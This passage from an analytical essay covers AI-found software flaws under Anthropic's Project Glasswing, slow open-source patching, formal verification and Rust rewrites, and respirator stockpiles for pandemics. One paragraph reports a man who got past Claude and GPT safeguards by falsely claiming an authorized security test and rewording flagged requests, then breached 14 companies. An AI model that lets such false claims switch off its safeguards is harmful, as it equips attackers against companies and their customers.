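| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
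| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, since about 91% of the assessed candidates were real. It was less reliable about severity, since only 62% were serious. Most of the candidates were not counted because nobody had assessed them yet. People had assessed 28% of those the model rated serious.

Anthropic or one of six security firms reproduces each flaw, judges its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. The maintainers then have to understand the report and design, test and release a patch, which users have to install. Many maintainers were already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for reports without waiting for a human check, and 175 of the 530 serious flaws reached them this way.

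Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some repairs. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

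Companies fixing their own code patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. Anthropic had also released Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

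A company can pay its own programmers, who already know the code, to drop other work and fix a flaw. It does not have to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real or keep it secret until a volunteer has time to fix it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write the patches.

This changes how the lead-time formula applies to software. AI had cut the research time to almost nothing but seemed unable to shorten the rest. Unlike the time concrete takes to set, much of that remaining time depended on who had the authority and staff to change the code. Paying more people to review reports before April 2026 would have been a useful early defense, and it wouldn't have required knowing any of the flaws in advance.

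### The count since May

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has checked Anthropic's figures several times. Anthropic publishes totals on a dashboard and lists individual flaws and their status in a public ledger. The two show very different numbers of repairs.

| Review | Candidates | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
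| May and June | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

In June, Garrity complained that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, although the dashboard listed 88 with public advisories. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar mismatch in September. His harsher November article, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), says that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months.

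The figure of 15 comes from the ledger, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report. Only 217 of those 629 flaws are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's count is therefore the better measure of repairs, although it doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

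Sources also disagree about how many flaws have reached maintainers. VulnCheck says Anthropic has made 7,349 findings public, while Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 reported to maintainers in 680 projects. VulnCheck's figure includes every entry in the ledger, even the 419 that Anthropic withdrew and more than 1,600 duplicates. Removing those leaves about 5,260, and most of the remaining difference is probably flaws that Anthropic has listed but not yet reported.

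By these figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws in November, up from 6% in May. At the autumn's pace of 208 patches in two months, they would need about three and a half years to patch the other 4,458. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because about half of the reports had gone out since September and maintainers will decide that some flaws are not worth fixing. But new reports are also arriving much faster than maintainers are patching flaws.

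Anthropic's own reviewers could not keep up either. In October the company started OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities over six months and had reviewed only about 6,000. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Skipping that check gets reports out sooner but leaves maintainers to weed out the bad ones.

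Checking reported flaws can take a lot of work, as the maintainers of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, have found. In May, Mythos Preview flagged five flaws in curl as confirmed. After hours of checking, the maintainers confirmed only one, which was of low severity. Of 34 later reports that curl made public, they rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. In late October they stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because there were so many.

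Curl is better tested than most software, so these figures may not be typical. But a wider comparison also suggests that Claude overstates how serious flaws are. In September, Garrity looked at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is labeled urgent, volunteers with little time can't tell which to fix first.

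Anthropic says 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were real flaws, but this is also less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total.

VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in the dispute, and its figures leave out the largest part of the program. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. These totals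 don't show how many of the flaws were fixed. If the partners repaired theirs as quickly as Mozilla did, the open-source figures make Glasswing look much less effective than it was, but outsiders cannot check how quickly the partners made repairs.

In October, Anthropic (2026) said that its partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." It had already set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which it announced in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

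### Schneier's criticism

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

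He was right about the patches. His complaint about secrecy is harder to judge, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint by listing a hash of each flaw's full description, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets people check later that the company has not changed its account. But by November Anthropic had revealed the details of only a small share of the flaws, and people can't tell from a hash whether a hidden flaw is serious.

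Schneier gave no evidence for his claim about other models, and a reader pointed out that he could hardly be sure without the data he was asking for. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview was much better than the previous Claude model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Schneier's claim looks stronger if it refers to competitors' models, because by June OpenAI had one that was nearly as good.

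### Finding flaws without fixing them

Finding a flaw can do harm if nobody fixes it for a year, because attackers may find the same flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes an earlier result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When both sides spend more, the extra money helps attackers at low levels of spending, because they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. At high levels it helps defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws and a thorough search can find nearly all of them.

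This assumes that defenders fix what they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other, and defenders patch a share *f* of the flaws they find before anyone attacks. On average, attackers can then use

100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*) flaws

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch everything they find | Usable flaws if they patch 12% |
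|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, equal improvements in both sides' search tools first make things worse and then much better. But if the share they patch is below the threshold of one half, any such improvement helps the attackers. Maintainers had patched 12% of reported open-source flaws by November, and at that rate better tools only make things worse.

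A head start helps defenders temporarily. If defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 5%, attackers have about 4.5 usable flaws at the 12% patching rate. Once attackers get the same tools, they have 80. The value of the head start therefore depends entirely on the repairs defenders make during it.

This calculation is simplified, because programmers keep adding code and some flaws matter far more than others. But it suggests that Anthropic was right to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and that it would have been better to support fixing them from the start.

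### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had completed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of shorter hacking exercises.

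This did not end the buffer as Toner defines it, because GPT-5.5 was not freely available for hacking either. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and loosened them only for defenders it had vetted. Still, two companies instead of one now had to keep the capability from attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many more companies to have it within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release it without safeguards.

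Restricted access can work fairly well while the developer controls the model. In October Anthropic expanded a program that places fewer restrictions on vetted security teams (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In a test with 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked an ordinary user on every task. A team approved to carry out test attacks completed 34, the same number as without safeguards.

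People can get around safeguards by lying, though. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was doing an authorized security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he reworded those requests. He was not very skilled, and had even edited his résumé on the server he launched the attacks from.

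Developers lose all such controls when a model's weights are public, so AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or a piece of encryption, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

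The price also fell, as Toner would expect. A full run of the long attack cost about $85 with either of the two older closed models. AISI estimates that it cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

An open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 if the gap, counted from April, is 4 to 7 months, and between October 2026 and February 2027 if the gap is as long as it was in 2025. Both ranges are uncertain because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its July results did not show whether open-weight models would match them as quickly as they had matched earlier models. AISI planned to test the next candidate, Kimi K3, once its developer released the weights.

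Defenders could reasonably have planned for a six-month head start. The head start was long enough for Mozilla but not for most volunteer maintainers. By early November, nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched 629 of almost 38,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source code.

Uren therefore thinks the debate about who should have access to Mythos is beside the point. He thinks governments cannot win by demanding stronger safeguards or imposing export bans, and should prepare for everyone to have such a model on a desktop computer. Toner would agree that everyone will eventually have one, but she thinks a delay of even a few months is worthwhile if defenders use it. Glasswing supports her view, since the partners found a great many flaws during those months.

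### The flaws that attackers use

Attackers ignore most flaws. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It knew of two, or 0.45%, that attackers had exploited. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and the other was in a file server made by Rejetto. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic has exaggerated the danger.

Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the low share may partly reflect Glasswing's success, because attackers have less use for a flaw that maintainers have already patched. If the same share held for the 4,458 reported flaws without a patch, attackers would exploit about 20 of them. Defenders could manage that many, but nobody knows which flaws they would be.

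Murphy and Stone give a more worrying explanation for such low numbers. Until recently, a skilled person had to choose the target, write the attack and find a way through the network, so attackers had far more flaws to choose from than they had time to use. Many companies have therefore escaped harm despite weak security because nobody has bothered to attack them. If AI does most of that work, companies that used to be too small to be worth the effort become worth attacking. The share of flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 may then be a poor guide to later years.

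### The slowest organizations

A patch protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone call companies with old software, few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

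These companies tend to spend more on security only after an attack. Murphy and Stone think this may have been a rational gamble while attacks were rare. Waiting for an attack also means that the response will come late in the places that need it most. Customers bear much of the damage when thieves steal their data, so a company's own losses give it too little reason to act.

Glasswing can help such companies only indirectly, by improving the software they buy. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need access to the best tools, and a small water company may not have anyone to use them.

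### The risks of patching in a hurry

Anthropic advises software makers to release patches faster and network operators to spend less time testing them. That has its own risks, because a bad patch can bring down the system it was supposed to protect. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. A hospital therefore has reason to be careful with a patch that nobody has had time to test.

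AI can speed up patch writing, but The Hacker News notes that the security companies 1Password and Veracode have both shown that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. People still have to review these patches, so the shortage of people remains a problem.

Whether to skip testing a patch depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that attackers would exploit 1 in 200 flaws while a company tests the patch, and that 1 in 100 untested patches causes an outage that testing would have prevented. Installing the patch immediately is then worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than twice as much as an outage. That is probably true of a flaw that lets a stranger take over a bank's servers, but not of most of the flaws on Anthropic's list. If AI raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 20, skipping the test would be worthwhile for any flaw where an attack would cost more than a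 fifth as much as an outage.

Other precautions reduce the need to patch quickly. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs because they help no matter which flaw an attacker uses or when its patch arrives. None requires a new AI model, and the 60% of British businesses without two-factor authentication could have introduced it years before Mythos Preview existed.

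## Rewriting and verifying software before it is attacked

Programmers can remove many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found, by rewriting old code in a language that rules out most memory errors or by proving mathematically that a program never does certain things. Better logs and two-factor authentication limit the damage from a flaw but leave it in the code.

Rewriting and verifying software both look more attractive when patches are unreliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models rarely blocked every known attack route without also changing how the program behaved. They often blocked some routes but left the underlying cause in place.

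### One flaw, a safe language and a proof

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a good example of what each method can do. It affected at least half a million servers. A visitor could send a server a message, state its length and ask for the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If someone sent one byte and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned that byte and the next 59,999 in its memory, which could include secret keys. *The Great Refactor*, a proposal by Bradley and Sastry for the Institute for Progress, puts the cost of cleaning up at $500 million or more.

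C lets a program read past the end of a message, which can expose secret keys to a visitor. Rust prevents this by checking the position before reading and stopping with an error if it is out of range. The Rust compiler also rejects many other memory mistakes before the program runs. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in code written in C and C++, a closely related language.

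Formal verification can show that the error never happens. Someone writes a specification, which is a property the program must have, and proves that the program has it for every allowed input. Let *m* be the number of bytes that arrived and *n* the number the visitor claims to have sent. The property here is that the server reads only positions 1 to *m* of the message. Suppose a programmer adds a line that discards the message if *n* is greater than *m*. The server then copies positions 1 to *n* only when *n* ≤ *m*, so it never reads a position beyond *m*.

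This short proof covers every possible message. Testing could not do that, because even a 20-byte message has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. But the proof guarantees only the stated property, which a server that discarded every message would also satisfy.

Proofs about real programs are far longer, so researchers check them with a proof assistant such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, in which a small core program verifies every step. This makes the work well suited to AI, because if a model invents a false step, the core program rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gave this as a reason to expect AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream.

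### Two kernels, with and without AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, verifying 7,500 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof, all written by hand. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years. The team spent roughly nine of those on tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take six person-years.

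In 2026 two MIT researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of about the same size. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the work took 102 days. That is about 0.56 person-years if both worked on it full time. The agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, which nobody has to read because Rocq checks it. The researchers laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

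The table extends these rates to 100 million lines, the amount of code that Bradley and Sastry want to make safe.

| Verification | Effort | Effort for 100 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 20 person-years | 267,000 person-years |
| Another kernel like seL4, by hand (the team's estimate) | 6 person-years | 80,000 person-years |
| xv6, with Claude Code | 0.56 person-years | 8,400 person-years |

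By this measure, reusable tools would have cut the cost by a factor of about three, and AI cut it by another factor of about 9.5. These figures are rough because large programs may be harder to verify per line and most code is simpler than a kernel.

The xv6 proof covers the startup code and several processor cores working at once. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists both as gaps in the seL4 proof. But the seL4 team has proved that its kernel keeps information confidential, while the xv6 proof does not rule out one program spying on another.

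### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on much more code but proved less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests run by Google's OSS-Fuzz service. These tests feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each test implies that no input passed through it should crash the library. Anthropic turned these implied properties into formal statements about the compiled programs, and Claude tried to prove them for all inputs under 64 MB rather than testing a sample.

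Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

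The guarantee covers only the code that those tests reach, in programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory. It does not show that the 123 libraries are secure in general. It also applies only to versions compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use. The proofs do not cover the machine code that most phones and laptops run, although repairs to the source code can help everyone. Anthropic also published some test specifications that Claude could not prove.

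A library can also do the wrong thing without crashing, for example by showing one customer another's records. Rust does not prevent such logic bugs, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Other teams are filling some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the design used in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. In November a Google DeepMind team went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Signal messaging app's library, compiled for Arm processors, provides the protections its protocol is meant to guarantee, including that stealing today's keys does not reveal yesterday's messages.

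*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Signal proofs run to 6.5 million lines and rest on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. If those 26,000 lines are wrong, the proofs may not establish what they were meant to. Even widely used models can contain errors, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the standard formal description of RISC-V. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a verification company, but the Signal project supports their claim, since people still guided the writing of its specifications.

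### Rewriting code in Rust

At $300,000 per person-year, verifying 100 million lines of code would cost about $2.5 billion, even at the xv6 rate. Translating the code into Rust gives a weaker guarantee but should be much cheaper. The Great Refactor would translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030 for $100 million, or $1 per line.

Bradley and Sastry expect human review, not translation, to be the main bottleneck. Their budget allots about $70 million to staff, $10 million to the maintainers of the libraries, and only $5 million to AI services. It includes 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. Each would have to check about 5,300 lines a day for five years, assuming 250 working days a year. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the plan depends on automated tests that compare the old and new versions.

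Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws and that each incident costs $4.8 million. Even a tenth of those savings would be twice the project's cost. But the money was still not in place in 2026, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The summary also reports that AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines under supervision. The proposal allows three to five years, so a project started in January 2027 would meet the 2030 target only on the shortest schedule.

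DARPA's TRACTOR program has funding, but for a different purpose, which is to develop the translation tools. When DARPA (2024) announced the program, it said that the obstacle had been rewriting old code at scale and that language models might remove it. The translations are supposed to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's work, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests them. One award of $5 million went to a team from four universities that wants to produce translations it can verify, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). In August 2026, Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* described a translator that anyone can download but is still experimental.

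A Microsoft research project aims for "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." At that rate, the Great Refactor's 100 million lines would take a little over eight engineer-years. SoftwareSeni reports that nobody has yet shown this rate at scale, and quotes the engineer in charge as saying the project was not a plan to rewrite Windows. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a huge program in months, and warns that company boards will be tempted to wait until such an engineer appears.

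### Was it right to wait?

Waiting made the proofs much cheaper. At $300,000 per person-year, the seL4 proof, finished in 2009, cost $6 million, while the xv6 proof cost about $170,000 in 2026. The owner of a similar kernel who waited those 17 years to verify it would have saved about $5.8 million, or $340,000 a year. Ignoring interest, waiting was the better choice if a proof would have prevented less than $340,000 in damage a year.

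Most of the fall in price came at the end, since Kleppmann was still only predicting it in December 2025. An owner who could have repeated the seL4 method for six person-years in 2024 but waited until 2026 saved about $1.6 million, or $800,000 a year. Waiting therefore saves the most just before the price drops, but it is hard to know in advance when that will happen. For widely used software, waiting can still cost more than it saves. Heartbleed's cleanup cost more than 80 times the $5.8 million saved by waiting the whole 17 years, although OpenSSL is much larger than seL4 and would have cost far more to verify.

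Some earlier work soon became obsolete. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs for projects like seL4. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) had reported better results from giving whole proof tasks to Claude Code, which was not built for proofs. Bradley and Sastry expected a similar outcome in translation, and advise against spending heavily on elaborate translation tools because general AI will probably solve much of the problem anyway.

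The Rust standard library is a similar case, though ordinary automation overtook the manual work there. In a public contest that began in November 2024, contributors wrote 725 checks by hand for one verification tool, and their progress leveled off after about a year. A new program then generated checks automatically and verified 11,970 of them, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The library has about 34,000 functions. The manual work was still useful because it had persuaded the Rust team to accept, on an experimental basis, formal descriptions of what a function requires and guarantees.

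### The work that made AI useful

Anthropic's project depended on the Rocq proof assistant, a model of the RISC-V processor, and hundreds of fuzz tests. People had developed proof assistants over decades, and programmers had written the fuzz tests to find bugs, not to support proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also used existing methods for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. If everyone had waited for AI to do this earlier work, the AI would have had much less to build on.

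This argument has limits, because AI can now build some of the tools as well. Kaashoek and Zeldovich developed their own verification framework within the same 102 days. Deciding what a program should do is harder to hand over to AI. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project on the memory safety of liblzma, a compression library, in which AI agents could propose changes to the specifications but people had to approve each one.

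Python is an even harder case because it has no precise written definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents write formal copies of functions from CPython, the main program that runs Python code, test the copies against the real program, and prove statements about them. By November they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that could crash Python or corrupt memory. Python's maintainers still have to decide how odd cases should behave when the manual does not settle it, and a faster prover does not help with those decisions.

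Early work on specifications and tests is therefore probably more useful than early work on proofs. Its value does not depend on which model writes the proof, and good tests also help people judge a translation. Bradley and Sastry want to start with libraries that already have enough tests to judge a translation by.

### Getting people to use the safer version

Android has gradually moved toward memory-safe languages, mainly by using them for new code. According to Bradley and Sastry, memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of its vulnerabilities over six years. Other developers could do the same without waiting for better tools to translate old code. But this approach leaves the old code in place, and the program keeps growing. ARIA, a British government research agency, warns that AI agents now write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has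 not kept up.

A rewrite can go quickly when the owner of the code wants it. By May 2026, Anthropic had merged about a million lines of Rust in a single change to Bun, its toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *AI and Rust triggers*, a FreeBSD forum thread about the change, a user asked who would fix the bugs. Volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time may ask the same question, especially if they don't know Rust.

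The maintainers who would have to accept a rewrite also have to deal with AI bug reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that GitHub and Microsoft tried to reduce that work by turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. The burden of a rewrite is harder to reduce, because whoever accepts it becomes responsible for all of the new code.

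Proofs can also require the maintainers' consent. The tool that the liblzma project used could not handle one function, so the proof covers a rewritten version. Users benefit only if the maintainers adopt that version. A proof about compiled code also has to be redone when the code changes. The seL4 team once spent about a person-year repairing its proof after a change that affected less than 5% of the code. With AI, such repairs should take much less work, but each project still has to include them in its release process.

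For these reasons, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs that have fewer than 200,000 lines and a concrete plan for adoption. Dnsmasq, which helps devices find addresses on a network, shows why the plan matters. Many home routers use it, and it had one main maintainer when researchers found serious memory flaws in it in 2017. AI might translate it in days, but a router would be safer only after its manufacturer released new firmware and somebody installed it. If the manufacturer no longer issues updates, the owner has to buy a new router.

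## Protective equipment, clean air and early detection against engineered pandemics

Biodefense is the main example of a defense that a society can't improvise, because nearly every protection against disease has a physical part that someone has to make and deliver. AI may design a vaccine against a new disease in days, but people still have to test it, equip factories, produce the doses and persuade patients to take them.

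Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, contrast pandemic defense with cybersecurity. Companies such as Mozilla used Mythos privately to patch their code, and may have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles and safer buildings take far longer, so the United States needs to start building them before a model exists that helps people make biological weapons. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn against relying only on reviews of new models before their release, because reviews don't supply defenses such as masks.

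They are too optimistic about cybersecurity, given how slowly open-source maintainers patched the flaws that Glasswing reported. But adding staff would speed up those repairs, whereas it wouldn't shorten a medical trial that has to follow its volunteers for six months.

AI is already speeding up the design work. In May 2026 OpenAI gave vetted biodefense developers access to a specialized model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). But Moulange argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that releasing a tool doesn't make anyone safer until vaccine developers need it, know about it and can fit it into their work. The Institute for Progress, in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), expects vaccines, antibody drugs and protective equipment to take years to develop and deploy even if AI accelerates the research. Even in the COVID-19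 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

Attackers have other advantages in biology. Moulange, summarizing an analysis by the research organization RAND, notes that a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered. More than 1,500 known pathogens infect humans. An attacker needs only one, but defenders who prepare disease by disease have to prepare for them all. Pathogen-agnostic defenses, which don't depend on knowing which disease will come, avoid this problem.

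*The four pillars* describes a plan by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving. The plan combines protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical treatments developed once the threat is known. The first three are early defenses meant to keep people alive and industry running until the treatments are ready. Snyder-Beattie thinks these three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. His team believes the plan could at least halve the risk from the worst biological catastrophes, according to 80,000 Hours.

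### Reusable respirators

Snyder-Beattie starts with breathing because it is the hardest route of infection to block. People can protect themselves from other routes by boiling water and washing their hands, but they have to keep breathing. Rich countries have largely stopped diseases that spread through water, while respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

He favors the elastomeric respirator, a tight-fitting rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Its protection factor is usually above 100, so the wearer inhales less than 1% of the particles in the surrounding air. *The four pillars* compares it with the alternatives.

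| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

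A reusable respirator costs no more per day than a disposable N95 and protects roughly ten times as well. Its filters last six months, and it can be stored for more than ten years. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear respirators with a protection factor of 100, each respirator lets through 1% of particles, so the healthy person inhales 1/10,000 as many as if neither wore one. The infected person's respirator must filter exhaled air for this to work, and not all models do.

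In 2018 the US National Academies found reusable respirators effective and practical for protecting health workers, according to Infection Control Today's *Reusable Respirators are an Effective Option for Protecting Healthcare Personnel* (2018). They also found that hospitals would have to solve problems with cleaning, storage, training and comfort.

The United States is far from having enough reusable respirators. By the estimates Snyder-Beattie uses, 12 to 45 million people would have to keep going to work to prevent a collapse of power, water, hospitals and other essential services. In April 2025, the great majority of respirators in the national stockpile were foreign-made disposables, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The center's earlier paper, *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024), proposed starting with 200,000 reusable ones for about $10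 million, enough to equip 0.5% of 40 million workers. Coefficient Giving has funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiles for infrastructure workers.

Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million respirators for under $500 million by the end of 2027, or less than $17 each. At the $50 per respirator he uses elsewhere, they would cost $1.5 billion, so the budget depends on a large fall in price. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, but someone would first have to test whether those respirators leak.

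### Stockpiling compared with starting production late

Suppose a country has 40 million essential workers and each needs one reusable respirator. The country can buy them all in advance for $2 billion or start production only once an outbreak begins. Suppose also that manufacturers need three months to set up and can then make 5 million a month. This assumption is not especially pessimistic, since the Johns Hopkins center says that increasing the supply of disposable masks in an emergency can take months. In the table, a "worker-month" is one worker going without a respirator for one month.

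| Plan | Spent before the outbreak | Everyone equipped after | Worker-months without a respirator |
|---|---|---|---|
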